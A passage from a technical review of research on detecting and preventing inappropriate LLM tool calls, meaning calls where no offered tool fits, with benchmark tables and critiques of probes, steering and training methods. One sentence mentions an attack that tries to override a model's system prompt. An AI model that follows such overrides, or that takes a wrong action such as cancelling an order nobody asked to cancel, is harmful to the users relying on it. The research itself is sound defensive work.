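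The label "uncertainty" may also be too narrow for u, which probably reflects some poor fit between the request and the tools as well. The component u is the part of a *mismatch* direction that overlaps with U-Space, and on BFCL it stops 41.9 percent of inappropriate calls, compared with 25.7 percent for U-Space's own score. Splitting the direction improves detection only slightly, since the undivided direction d plus entropy stops 50.1 percent on BFCL, 2.1 points less than T-Lens. The main benefit of the split is that it gives a reason for each decision.

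### Changing the tool or the argument

An experiment that changes one thing at a time gives better evidence for two separate signals. It used 192 BFCL requests and four models, and measured how many standard deviations each edit moved u and a.

One edit gave the correct tool the name and description of another function from the same field but kept its parameters. For example, a request to book a hotel might come with a function that only checks availability. As in SABEval, the request's details still fit the parameters, but the tool does the wrong job. Applicability (where a higher value means a poorer fit) rose by 1.5 to 5.9 in all four models, and uncertainty rose by less. Renaming and rewording the correct tool without changing its meaning changed neither signal by more than 0.3, so new wording alone can't explain the effect.

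In another edit, the tool stayed the same but one argument became ambiguous. The request was for "2 (2 or 4) nights", and the comparison version was for "2 (2, not 4) nights". Uncertainty rose by 0.5 to 4.0. Applicability did not rise in three of the models, but in Gemma 3 12B it rose about half as much as uncertainty.

The signals therefore respond to different problems, but they are not independent. This could help the shop tell an unclear order number from a missing tool. The experiment does not show that the model uses the applicability signal when it decides whether to call. To test that, researchers would have to push the hidden state along d_A and see whether the model declines more often, as Braun and colleagues did for uncertainty.

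### Would any negative words do?

One of the paper's controls casts doubt on the name "applicability". The researchers rebuilt T-Lens 50 times from word pairs that have nothing to do with tools, such as "happy/unhappy". With the same type of threshold, these versions stopped 53.8 percent of inappropriate calls on average, compared with 56.4 percent for the original T-Lens and 41.4 percent for entropy alone. The versions built from unrelated words therefore achieved roughly four-fifths of the original's improvement over entropy, and five of the 50 did as well as the original or better.

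The choice of words matters. Sets of random words from a task-related pool averaged 33.6 percent, worse than entropy alone, and only three of 200 such sets matched T-Lens. The useful words seem to be those that express negation. The hidden state may contain a general signal of negation, common to "unfit", "unavailable" and even "unhappy", and T-Lens may mostly read that signal.

A developer who only wants to stop bad calls does not need to know what the direction means, but the explanations depend on its meaning. If the signal were general negativity, a report that a tool does not fit would be misleading. The swapped-tool experiment suggests that the signal is more specific, but Malagnino and colleagues do not report the same experiment for the "unhappy" directions, which might respond to a wrong tool just as strongly.

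### Two other benchmarks

To see whether the directions work on other data, the researchers kept them unchanged and set only the scale and the threshold from the new data. They tested six models on adapted versions of MetaTool and RelyToolBench, which comes from *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024). Each request appears once with a suitable tool and once without.

On RelyToolBench, T-Lens stopped 55.2 percent of inappropriate calls while blocking 5 percent of necessary ones. P(True) stopped 19.2 percent, and the best score from a single answer stopped 22.8 percent. Most of the solid evidence for this lead comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which made 68 inappropriate calls in 203 cases. T-Lens stopped 76.5 percent of them, compared with 48.5 percent for the best alternative. The other five models made only 6 to 11 inappropriate calls each, so one call changes a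 model's result by 9 to 17 percentage points. T-Lens stopped none of the seven made by Qwen3-32B.

MetaTool mainly tests tool selection. According to *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), it has 4,287 cases and 199 tools, and one subtask tests whether a model can say that no suitable tool is available. In the adapted version, each request comes with ten plugins that take no arguments. On this version, T-Lens stopped only 16.5 percent of inappropriate calls, and the cone alignment score stopped 12.5 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. P(True) stopped 34.7 percent.

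The researchers suggest that when a model chooses one plugin out of ten, the choice is easier to judge with a direct question about the chosen plugin. Timing may also matter, because T-Lens reads the hidden state before the model has named a plugin, whereas P(True) uses a question about a particular one. The two methods differ less over the full range of thresholds, with AUROCs of 0.755 for T-Lens and 0.773 for P(True).

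### A threshold that blocks too much

The 5 percent limit holds only if new requests resemble the calibration requests. To test what happens when they don't, Malagnino and colleagues set thresholds on BFCL's curated requests and applied them to its user-contributed requests.

| Method | Inappropriate calls stopped | Necessary calls blocked | Fully correct calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Lens | 72.3% | 18.8% | 14.0% |
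| P(True) | 62.6% | 18.7% | 13.7% |
| Output entropy | 58.5% | 15.5% | 9.1% |
| G-NLL | 34.5% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Trained probe | 76.0% | 20.8% | 17.1% |

T-Lens blocked nearly four times as many necessary calls as intended, and every method in the table blocked at least twice its target. Users' requests evidently raise all of these scores even when a tool fits. A developer who tunes a check on tidy test requests can expect many more blocked calls after launch.

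The remedy is to recalibrate on real traffic. In the main test, 209 to 383 necessary calls per configuration were enough. But someone has to confirm that those requests needed a tool, and repeat the work whenever the users or the functions change noticeably.

### Why G-NLL does worse here

G-NLL's AUROC of 0.685 is far below the value of about 0.82 that Ye and colleagues' results imply for inappropriate calls. Both tests use BFCL, but they differ in which calls count as good, which models and cases are used, and whether the models reason first.

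In the T-Lens test, the good calls include necessary calls with wrong arguments. G-NLL tends to be high for these faulty calls too, which lowers the AUROC. If f is the share of necessary calls that are faulty, then

AUROC(necessary) = (1 − f) · AUROC(correct) + f · AUROC(faulty)

Suppose G-NLL cannot distinguish an inappropriate call from a faulty one, so that the last AUROC is 0.5. If f is 20 percent, 0.82 falls to about 0.76. It would fall to 0.685 only if f were 42 percent. Ye and colleagues' models got about 8 percent of simple requests wrong and 13 percent of all answerable ones. *T-Lens* does not report f, and its user-contributed requests are probably harder, but the choice of good calls is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

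The other scores also suggest that the loss particularly affects scores based on the answer's tokens. Faulty calls should lower P(True) too, yet it reaches 0.820 here, compared with roughly 0.78 in the earlier test. The average log-probability of the answer, which corresponds to AVG, falls along with G-NLL, so length is not the main problem either. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies may not have set up P(True) in the same way.

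Reasoning could produce this pattern. If a model chooses a call while reasoning, any uncertainty is in the reasoning, which G-NLL leaves out. Output entropy, which includes the reasoning, reaches 0.800. Larger models might also assign higher probability to the calls they write. The irrelevance cases differ too, since Ye and colleagues used only curated ones, while most of those in *T-Lens* come from users.

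The published figures are not detailed enough to separate the effects of these last three causes. Gemma 3 4B and 12B were tested in both studies, but their results can't be compared directly because Ye and colleagues show results for individual models only in plots, and *T-Lens* gives only averages for G-NLL. Separate averages for the configurations with and without reasoning would also help.

*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* also reports low values, from 0.51 to 0.62 across seven models, for token log-probabilities and for agreement among five samples, though it studies hallucinated tool calls rather than irrelevance cases. Developers who plan to rely on G-NLL should therefore measure it on calls from the model they will use, especially if that model reasons before it answers.

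## Detectors trained to catch bad calls

Unlike uncertainty scores such as G-NLL, a trained detector needs example calls labelled right or wrong, but it can combine many weak signs of a bad call. The reference probe in the T-Lens test was trained on inappropriate calls. Most collections of labelled calls contain few of these, so several research groups have trained detectors on ordinary errors instead. Such a detector may miss an otherwise flawless call to a tool that doesn't fit the request.

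### Learning from disagreement between answers

Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, built a detector that replaces doubtful calls with "I don't know". The model answers each request two to five times, and the filter computes three kinds of features from the answers:

- Text features measure how much the answers differ. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the filter measures how far apart the vectors lie.
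- Probability features include the lowest token probability and the entropy.
- Hidden-state features apply the same measures of spread to the model's own final internal vectors.

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turns these features into one estimate of uncertainty.

The training data come from BFCL's answerable Python requests. GPT-4.1-mini wrote five new versions of each request, keeping the functions and the correct call the same. The training data therefore include no irrelevance cases, so BFCL's irrelevance cases test whether the filter can detect a kind of mistake it wasn't trained on.

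To judge the filter, Broecker and colleagues subtract incorrect outputs from correct ones:

IDKS = (C − I) / N

The score is (C − I)/N, where C is the number of correct outputs, I the number of incorrect ones and N the total. An abstention counts as zero. A model that gets six of ten requests right scores (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. If a filter then withholds three of the four wrong answers and one of the six right ones, the score rises to (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4.

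The table shows scores for Llama 3.2 3B. The last two columns give each gain as a share of what a perfect filter could achieve, assuming every unfiltered output counts as either right or wrong. For irrelevance cases, a starting score of 0.025 then means that 51 percent of outputs are right and 49 percent wrong, so a perfect filter would score about 0.51.

| Requests | No filter | Text features | All features | Share of possible gain, text | Share of possible gain, all |
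|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.229 | 3% | 42% |
| Simple | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.743 | −17% | 23% |
| Multiple | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.760 | 17% | 40% |
| Parallel | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.670 | 26% | 47% |
| Parallel-multiple | 0.320 | 0.465 | 0.490 | 43% | 50% |
| APIGen (synthetic requests) | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.541 | 34% | 60% |

With all features, the filter does about as well on irrelevance cases as on several kinds of answerable request, even though it was trained only on answerable requests. Almost all of this performance comes from the probability features, which raise the irrelevance score to 0.217 before hidden states are added. Differences between the texts barely help on irrelevance cases, but on parallel-multiple requests they alone achieve 43 percent of the possible gain.

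This is to be expected if the model often repeats the same inappropriate call. The sampling settings make repetition more likely, because at each step Llama samples only from the most probable tokens that together reach 60 percent. If the probability of opening with a call is 65 percent, all five answers will open with a call, even if a refusal had most of the remaining 35 percent.

Broecker and colleagues acknowledge that the filter, like semantic entropy, fails when every answer contains the same mistake. In their example, a user wants the average of a list of decimal numbers, and the model calls a function for whole numbers all five times. They suggest adding an outside check of data types. That would catch this mistake, but it would not catch `cancel_order(id=4182)` in reply to a question about delivery, because the order number has the right type.

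The irrelevance result is hard to interpret because a group of answers counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct. Four refusals and one call therefore count as an error, even though a system that used only one of those answers would usually have declined. Such mixed groups are also the easiest for the filter to detect.

The score also treats "I don't know" as neutral even in an irrelevance case, where declining is the right response. Replacing a correct refusal with "I don't know" therefore lowers the score, though the user is hardly worse off. A filter would score 0.229 if it stopped 42 percent of the wrong outputs and left every refusal alone, or if it stopped all the wrong outputs and replaced 55 percent of the refusals. The second filter would be much better for the shop's customers, but the published score does not show which of the two the real filter more closely resembles.

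### Errors missing from the training data

A detector can also work from a single answer. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained linear probes on the hidden state h at the last token of a call:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 BFCL requests in Python, Java and JavaScript. They left out four models that made too many mistakes and trained a separate probe on every fifth layer of the others.

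Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and those for 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those for models with around 8 billion. Perplexity, which ranks calls exactly as AVG does, averaged 0.80 for the large models but only 0.62 for the smaller ones. But to catch 90 percent of errors, a probe also flags about 34 percent of correct calls in the large models and 50 to 60 percent in the smaller ones.

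Yeats and colleagues sort the errors into six types. Averaged over the 14 remaining models, their shares of all responses are as follows.

| Error type | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Wrong value for an argument | 5.7% |
| Wrong data type | 4.0% |
| Output that a program cannot parse | 1.9% |
| Unnecessary call | 0.8% |
| Missing parameter | 0.8% |
| Invented tool or parameter name | 0.5% |

The "unnecessary call" type most likely covers a second call made alongside the needed one, not an inappropriate call. The researchers define it as a call made when none is required, but every request they took from BFCL requires one call. They did not use BFCL's irrelevance cases, so their results concern ordinary errors.

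Yeats and colleagues trained probes on three of the error types and tested them on the other three to see whether they recognise unfamiliar errors. AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many models, and the large models again did better. They conclude that the probes detect incorrectness in general rather than particular patterns. This is encouraging for irrelevance cases, but the evidence is indirect. When the probes were trained on wrong values, missing parameters and unparseable output, about three-quarters of the unfamiliar errors in the test were wrong data types, which are visible in the call itself. An inappropriate call may have no visible flaw.

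Changing the dataset also hurts the probes. Probes trained and tested on 35,781 requests from Glaive, a public function-calling dataset, reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98, both for all errors together and for wrong values alone, the only error type with its own published AUROC. When the researchers trained a probe for wrong values on Glaive and tested it on BFCL, or the reverse, AUROC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75. A developer who trained such a probe on answerable benchmark requests and used it on real irrelevance cases would be changing both the dataset and the kind of error.

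Bhandari (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, found that when an attack tried to override the system prompt, simple uncertainty scores beat a probe trained on ordinary tool use.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector built from hidden states. It averages a model's hidden states over a few example requests for each tool, which gives one vector per tool, and compares a new request's hidden state with these vectors. The model is more likely to choose the wrong tool when the request is almost equally close to two of them, and this signal reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on BFCL. The signal is suited to confusion between two tools and can miss requests that no tool fits. The shop's original setup has only `cancel_order`, so there is no second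 vector to compare. Even with several tools, a request can lie much nearer to one than to any other when that tool can't serve it.

### A detector trained on inappropriate calls

In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for over-calling, their term for making a call when no offered tool applies. Half of their test prompts for this failure list no tools, and the other half list one plausible but unsuitable tool. They trained separate detectors for two other failures: making no call when a suitable tool is available, and calling the right tool with wrong argument values.

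The PRISMS method examines individual neurons in the model's multilayer perceptrons. Each neuron adds a vector to the hidden state, and the length of this vector measures the neuron's contribution. PRISMS selects the 3 percent of neurons that contribute most when the model fails and the 3 percent that contribute most when it behaves correctly. It then fits a probe to both groups together, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

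Across six Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models, the over-calling detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 using the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The detector for wrong arguments used the finished call and reached 0.86 to 0.90. Detecting over-calling took as few as 2 to 16 neurons, while detecting wrong arguments took about 128.

Randomly chosen sets of neurons, equal in number and spread over the layers in the same way, detected failures almost as well as the title's "few neurons", so the information must be present in many places rather than in a special circuit for misuse. In Qwen3-4B, the over-calling signal gets stronger in later layers, while wrong arguments are about equally detectable at every depth. This supports treating over-calling and ordinary errors, such as wrong arguments, as separate problems, with one check before the model answers and another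 after it has written a call.

An AUROC close to 1 is remarkable given the figures for other methods, but the design of the test explains part of it. Ke and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and kept only prompts on which the model called a tool every time or never. For Qwen3-4B, this removed 22 of 177 test prompts, presumably the hardest to classify. The selection is also useful because it leaves only failures that the model makes in every sample. The "I don't know" filter is weakest on these failures, but a probe detects them.

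Prompts that list no tools also make the detector's task easier. When Qwen3-4B always wrote its most likely answer, it called a nonexistent tool on 53.4 percent of those prompts but called the unsuitable tool on only 1.1 percent of the others. A detector that used only whether the prompt listed any tools would therefore have an AUROC of roughly 0.83 on this model. The actual detector reached 0.994, so it must use other information too, but the test provides little evidence of how it would handle unsuitable tools.

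Llama 3.1 8B provides better evidence. It called the unsuitable tool on 22.8 percent of prompts and almost never called a tool when the prompt listed none. The probe's AUROC was 0.996, so at least in this model, a probe can detect when the model will wrongly call the one listed tool.

Ke and colleagues do not test cases like those in SABEval, where the request's details match the tool's parameters. Their prompts with an unsuitable tool are evidently much easier for Qwen3-8B to decline. It made a call on only about 1 percent of them, compared with 34 percent of SABEval's cases.

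### Changing the decision instead of blocking the call

Ke and colleagues also used the neurons they had identified to prevent the failures. They averaged what these neurons add to the hidden state when the model behaves correctly, then subtracted the average for failures. Adding the resulting direction while the model runs makes the model less likely to call a tool. A second direction, built from missed calls, makes a call more likely.

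Applying the first direction to every prompt nearly eliminated over-calling in Qwen3-4B, but it also lowered the share of prompts on which the model called a required tool from 75.6 to 51.1 percent. PRISMS therefore steers the model only when a detector predicts a failure. The table gives percentages before and after this selective steering.

| Model | Calls with no tools listed | Calls with one unsuitable tool | Required tool called |
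|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.4 → 0.0 | 7.9 → 2.2 | 86.7 → 97.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.4 → 6.8 | 1.1 → 0.0 | 75.6 → 91.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.1 → 0.0 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 95.6 → 97.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.0 → 2.3 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 79.1 → 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 22.8 → 9.6 | 68.5 → 75.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.5 → 1.5 | 5.4 → 5.0 | 7.8 → 50.8 |

Ke and colleagues report that over-calling fell by 80 percent on average. Most of the drop comes from prompts without tools, where the average rate fell from 19.7 to 1.9 percent. When prompts included one unsuitable tool, as in BFCL's irrelevance cases, the rate fell from 6.6 to 3.2 percent. Llama accounts for most of that improvement, since three of the Qwen models called the unsuitable tool on only one prompt in 89 to begin with.

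Unusually, necessary calls also became more frequent in these results. A check that only withholds calls can't cause such an increase, because it can't add a call that the model failed to make.

It is less clear how much the exact direction matters. On Qwen3-4B, applying a random direction to the flagged prompts lowered overall over-calling from 27.1 to 5.6 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for the real direction. Disturbing that model on flagged prompts, even in a random direction, seems to prevent many bad calls. On Llama, a random direction did not help.

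Steering in either direction had no effect on wrong arguments. For these errors, PRISMS can only flag the finished call, and the developer must decide whether to block it or ask the model to try again.

### Whether the model needs a tool at all

Other detectors predict whether the model could manage without a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the When2Tool benchmark for this purpose. Its 18 environments cover calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures. Easy tasks include naming the capital of France, and hard ones include looking up facts about invented places, which no model could have learned in training.

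The researchers had each model attempt each task without tools. If the model succeeded, they labeled the task as not needing a tool for that model. They trained a linear probe on 900 tasks, using hidden states from all layers at the last token of the prompt. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's predictions of whether a model needed a tool had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

The models' behaviour did not reflect this information well. Llama 3.3 70B could solve about three-quarters of the easy tasks without tools, yet made 1,482 tool calls on 750 of them. Sun and colleagues therefore use the probe's prediction to set the first sentence of the model's reply, and the model writes the rest. If the probe predicts that no tool is needed, the reply starts with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question."

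For Qwen3-4B, this cut the number of calls by 38 percent, while accuracy fell slightly, from 89.2 to 88.5 percent. Llama 3.1 8B often did not follow the opening sentence, and its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 69.7 percent. The researchers also let other signals choose the opening sentence for Qwen3-4B. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4 percent with the probe, 87.1 percent when they asked the model whether it could do the task alone, and 85.6 percent with the probability of the first token of a call. As with T-Lens, the hidden states were more informative than the output.

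The word "know" in the title is stronger than the experiment can support. Finding a pattern in hidden states with a probe does not show that the model uses it. The pattern may partly reflect something as simple as the length of the numbers in a sum. Sun and colleagues trained another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. With a strict threshold, it reached 82.2 percent accuracy, close to the original probe's 84.8 percent at a similar number of calls. They say they cannot rule out such surface cues.

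### Knowing and doing

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to find where the information gets lost. They tested four Qwen3 and Llama models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it gave at least one wrong answer in ten attempts without the tool.

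The models' choices did not match this definition on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made an unneeded call on 38.2 percent of problems and missed a needed one on 3.5 percent, while Llama 3.2 3B missed a needed call on 39.0 percent.

The researchers then trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. In the late layers, at the last token before the answer, the probes' directions were almost perpendicular. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need for the tool, the first probe had predicted the need correctly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these errors arise mainly because models fail to act on what they recognise, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

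The method favours that conclusion. The "knowing" is the output of a probe that the researchers trained to match the true need. The better they train the probe, the more of the model's mistakes are counted as failures of "doing", whether or not the model uses the information. Perpendicular directions are also weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Steering the model along the need direction would be a stronger test, and so would steering along the applicability signal in T-Lens.

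### "No tool needed" is not "no tool fits"

Every task in When2Tool comes with a tool that can solve it, unlike irrelevance cases, where no available tool can. The right response depends partly on whether such a tool is available.

| | A listed tool fits | No listed tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer alone | Answer directly | Answer directly |
| The model cannot answer alone | Call the tool | Say that it cannot help |

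The need probes by Sun and colleagues distinguish requests that need a tool from those the model can handle alone, and only where an available tool fits. An irrelevance detector must determine whether any available tool fits. BFCL's triangle question asks for an area but offers a body mass index function. A need probe would probably steer the model away from that function, correctly, but only because the model can calculate the area itself. The probe wouldn't assess whether the function fits the request.

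The method would work less well for the shop's customer who asks when order 4182 will arrive. The model can't know the delivery date, so an accurate need probe would indicate that it needs a tool. The method would then begin the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question", even though the only tool on the list is `cancel_order`. That opening could cause the model to call `cancel_order`, which a safeguard should prevent, and a more accurate probe would make this more likely.

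Ke and colleagues retrained a probe of the same design on their over-calling data, and it reached an AUROC of 0.978 for Qwen3-4B. The method can therefore detect inappropriate calls if trained on examples of them, but a probe trained only to detect whether a tool is needed may not detect them. Without retraining, the Qwen3-4B probe dropped to between 0.67 and 0.80 on six question-answering datasets that involve searching, even though the task there is still to judge whether a tool is needed.

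A steering direction also transferred, in the opposite order. The direction Ke and colleagues built from over-calling reduced unneeded calls on When2Tool by 18.5 percentage points more than a random direction did. They interpret this as a shared tendency to call tools. Such a tendency can produce both kinds of call, so weakening it reduces both, but that doesn't help a system judge whether a particular tool fits.

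Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate the two questions explicitly. They define need by how well a model does without a tool, and utility by how much its score changes when it uses one:

utility = score with the tool − score without it

A model may need help and still gain nothing from its tool. Web search improved 44 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers in cases where the model needed help, but worsened 32 percent in cases where it already did well alone.

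Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on hidden states to predict need and utility. For most of the open models, the need classifier was more accurate than asking the model whether it needed help. The utility classifier did not reliably predict which calls would help, and adding a description of the tool to the prompt did not consistently improve it. They explain that need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the tool will return.

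Their result leaves open the possibility that hidden states reveal whether a tool applies. All their tools suited the tasks, and utility varied because a search might find good or bad pages, or because a model might misuse a calculator's result, neither of which is visible before the call. But the description of `cancel_order` makes clear whether it can report a delivery date, so a detector could in principle read this from the prompt, as the PRISMS result for Llama suggests. To train such a detector, a developer would need requests the model can answer alone and requests it can't, with both kinds paired with tools that fit and tools that don't. Otherwise, the detector might only learn to recognise when the model needs a tool.

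## What training and reasoning do to a model's readiness to decline

Developers can train the model itself to decline instead of relying on a separate detector. But like a detector, the model may just learn to call tools less often, without getting better at recognising a tool that doesn't fit. Its irrelevance score then rises, but when a customer asks the shop to cancel an order, the model may reply politely without cancelling it.

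### A model that stopped calling

In an extreme case, Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026, *HobbyLM*) built a 500-million-parameter model from scratch and fine-tuned it on about 816,000 function-calling examples. They then added multi-turn conversations containing both calls and prose summaries, and tested each version on 150 requests per BFCL category.

| Training data | Irrelevance accuracy | Accuracy on simple requests |
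|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Mixture with 21% multi-turn conversations | 90.7% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn conversations only | 95.3% | 0.0% |

The last model's irrelevance score is higher than the 89.6 percent that Qwen3-4B reached with Kovalenko and Redchych's best recipe, but the last model got none of the simple requests right. Ganesan and colleagues suggest that the summaries taught the model to default to prose replies rather than to tell suitable tools from unsuitable ones.

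The first version also barely distinguished cases where a function fits from cases where none does. It made a call in 77.8 percent of BFCL's relevance cases, where a function fits, and in 84.7 percent of the irrelevance cases. Its Youden's index is therefore −0.07, about the same as for a model that ignores the functions. This figure is rough because the relevance set is very small. Still, training seems to have changed the model from usually calling a function to nearly always answering in prose.

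Ganesan and colleagues chose to force calls in deployment. Whenever a request comes with tools, their software writes the opening bracket of a call, and the model has to continue from there. With this policy, the shop's assistant would answer every delivery question by calling `cancel_order`.

### Three versions of a request

When2Call would expose a model like this, because calling a tool, asking a question and admitting inability are each the right response to about a third of its test questions. Ross and colleagues built it from user-contributed requests in BFCL, using Mixtral 8x22B to select those that need a tool. They turned most of these into three questions each. The first is the original request, which the model should answer with a function call. The second leaves out a required parameter, so the model should ask for it. The third is a new question, written by Mixtral, on a related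 subject, and the tool cannot answer it. For the shop, the three would be "Cancel order 4182", "Cancel my order" and "When will order 4182 arrive?"

In the main version of the test, the researchers give the model the request and the tools, then compare the probabilities it assigns to four ready-made replies, one of each type. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, it writes its own reply instead, and GPT-4-Turbo sorts that reply into one of the same four types.

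Models from 2024 did poorly, and in different ways. On the 1,295 questions that no listed tool could answer, Llama 3.1 70B chose to call a tool 80 percent of the time. Qwen2.5 72B did so 37 percent of the time, but it chose to say it could not answer only 4 percent of the time. Its most common choice, at 46 percent, was a follow-up question, which doesn't help when no further detail would make the tool suitable. BFCL's rule would give these follow-up questions full credit because they contain no call.

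The two benchmarks can also rank models differently. GPT-4-Turbo gave the right type of reply to 64 percent of 300 When2Call questions, slightly more than GPT-4o's 61 percent. But GPT-4-Turbo declined in only 36 percent of BFCL's irrelevance cases, compared with 84 percent for GPT-4o.

### Imitation and preference training

Ross and colleagues then trained three versions of each of two Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models, which have four and eight billion parameters. The baseline learned from public examples of tool use. The second version also learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate correct replies to new questions in the style of When2Call. The third started from the baseline and went through preference training, which shows the model a good and a bad reply to the same request and makes the good one relatively more likely. To protect the model's ability to call tools, half of these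 pairs contained a correct call and a damaged copy of it, such as one with a wrong argument.

The new training questions came from APIGen, so the BFCL scores show whether the effect of training extends to other data. The last column gives the lower bound on Youden's index, calculated from the two BFCL scores.

| Model and training | BFCL irrelevance | BFCL answerable requests | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
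| 4B, baseline | 41.1% | 57.9% | −0.01 |
| 4B, supervised | 67.5% | 51.7% | 0.19 |
| 4B, preference | 77.4% | 54.0% | 0.31 |
| 8B, baseline | 36.3% | 62.2% | −0.02 |
| 8B, supervised | 61.0% | 57.5% | 0.19 |
| 8B, preference | 78.1% | 62.5% | 0.41 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both models decline more often but lowered their accuracy on answerable requests by about 5 or 6 points. Preference training further improved accuracy on requests that no tool fit, and the larger model's accuracy on answerable requests did not fall. A general reluctance to call tools can't explain that result, because it would have made the model skip many necessary calls.

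The results on When2Call itself are less favourable to preference training. These are the 8B model's choices.

| Training | Chose a call when a tool fitted | Chose a call when none did | Correctly admitted inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97% | 41% | 17% |
| Supervised | 88% | 22% | 40% |
| Preference | 77% | 8% | 66% |

Youden's index is 0.56 for the baseline, 0.66 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.68 after preference training. On this test, the two methods are about equally good at separating the two situations, and preference training mostly makes the model decline more often. In the shop, nearly a quarter of valid cancellations would not be carried out.

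The multiple-choice format may exaggerate that loss. Preference training makes refusals in a particular wording more probable, and the test offers refusals in similar wording. The same model's F1 score, which balances missed and mistaken choices of each type, was 52.4 on the multiple-choice version and 66.1 when it wrote its own replies. The published breakdown by type covers only the multiple-choice version, so it does not show how many necessary calls the model would miss when writing its own replies.

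Ross and colleagues also tried easier training examples, pairing tools at random with unrelated questions, but these did not work as well. They raised the 4B model's score on When2Call but made it call tools too rarely on BFCL's answerable requests. A model may learn little from random pairs about judging a tool that nearly fits.

### Giving the model another option

In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue that a model that can only call tools must go wrong whenever no tool fits. Their method, Relign, adds two actions. The model can use `ChangeTools` to report that it needs a different tool, as it should when the shop's customer asks about delivery, and `TalkToUser` to ask for a missing order number.

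One taxonomy divides "tool hallucination" into four kinds. The model may choose an unsuitable or nonexistent tool, repeat a call it has already made, format a call incorrectly, or invent the content of an argument. Calling a tool when none fits is an error of the first kind, but it can also involve the last if the model has to make up an argument.

Their benchmark, RelyToolBench, starts with 348 solvable tasks. The researchers made 262 unsolvable tasks by hiding parameters and 348 more by replacing the tools with mismatched ones. They altered training tasks in the same two ways and first taught the models to respond with the new actions. For preference training, they then sampled ten attempts at each task and ranked correct calls above new actions, and new actions above hallucinated calls.

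The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The hallucination rate is the share of hallucinated calls in each task, averaged over tasks. The reliable pass rate is the share of tasks passed, minus the share in which a hallucinated call affected the outcome.

| Training | Hallucination rate | Reliable pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool use | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| StepTool (rewards for each step) | 52.9% | 65.7% |
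| New actions, supervised only | 23.4% | 69.6% |
| Preference training only | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Relign (both stages) | 14.6% | 77.2% |

Most of the improvement depends on first teaching the model that it has another option. Preference training alone helps little, perhaps because the model seldom produces the new actions that the researchers want to reward. When Xu and colleagues increased ordinary tool-use training from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the pass rate rose, but hallucination stayed level or increased slightly.

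The overall figures do not rule out a general reluctance to call tools. A task with no tool calls has a hallucination rate of zero, and nearly two-thirds of the tasks are unsolvable. If the grader passed every honest admission of failure, a model that never called a tool would have a reliable pass rate of about 64 percent, almost the same as the baseline.

Two other results count against that explanation, because a model that had merely become reluctant to call tools would have done worse on both. Relign improved the scores on the solvable tasks taken separately. When the prompt included the right documentation, it also slightly raised Llama's accuracy on all three parts of APIBench, a different benchmark where each request needs a call. On one part, accuracy rose from 86.1 to 88.9 percent.

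The size of the gain on RelyToolBench is less certain because GPT-4o both sorted the attempts for preference training and graded the final test, so the models may have partly learned GPT-4o's criteria for hallucination. People agreed with GPT-4o's judgements about 93 percent of the time.

### Training a model to reason

When2Call and Relign train models to decline, but other training may unintentionally make models less likely to do so. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports that models hallucinate tools more often after training that improves their reasoning.

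Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, uses 296 tools in two settings. In one, the user asks for a tool by name, but the prompt lists no tools. In the other, the user describes a task, and the prompt offers only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both settings is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

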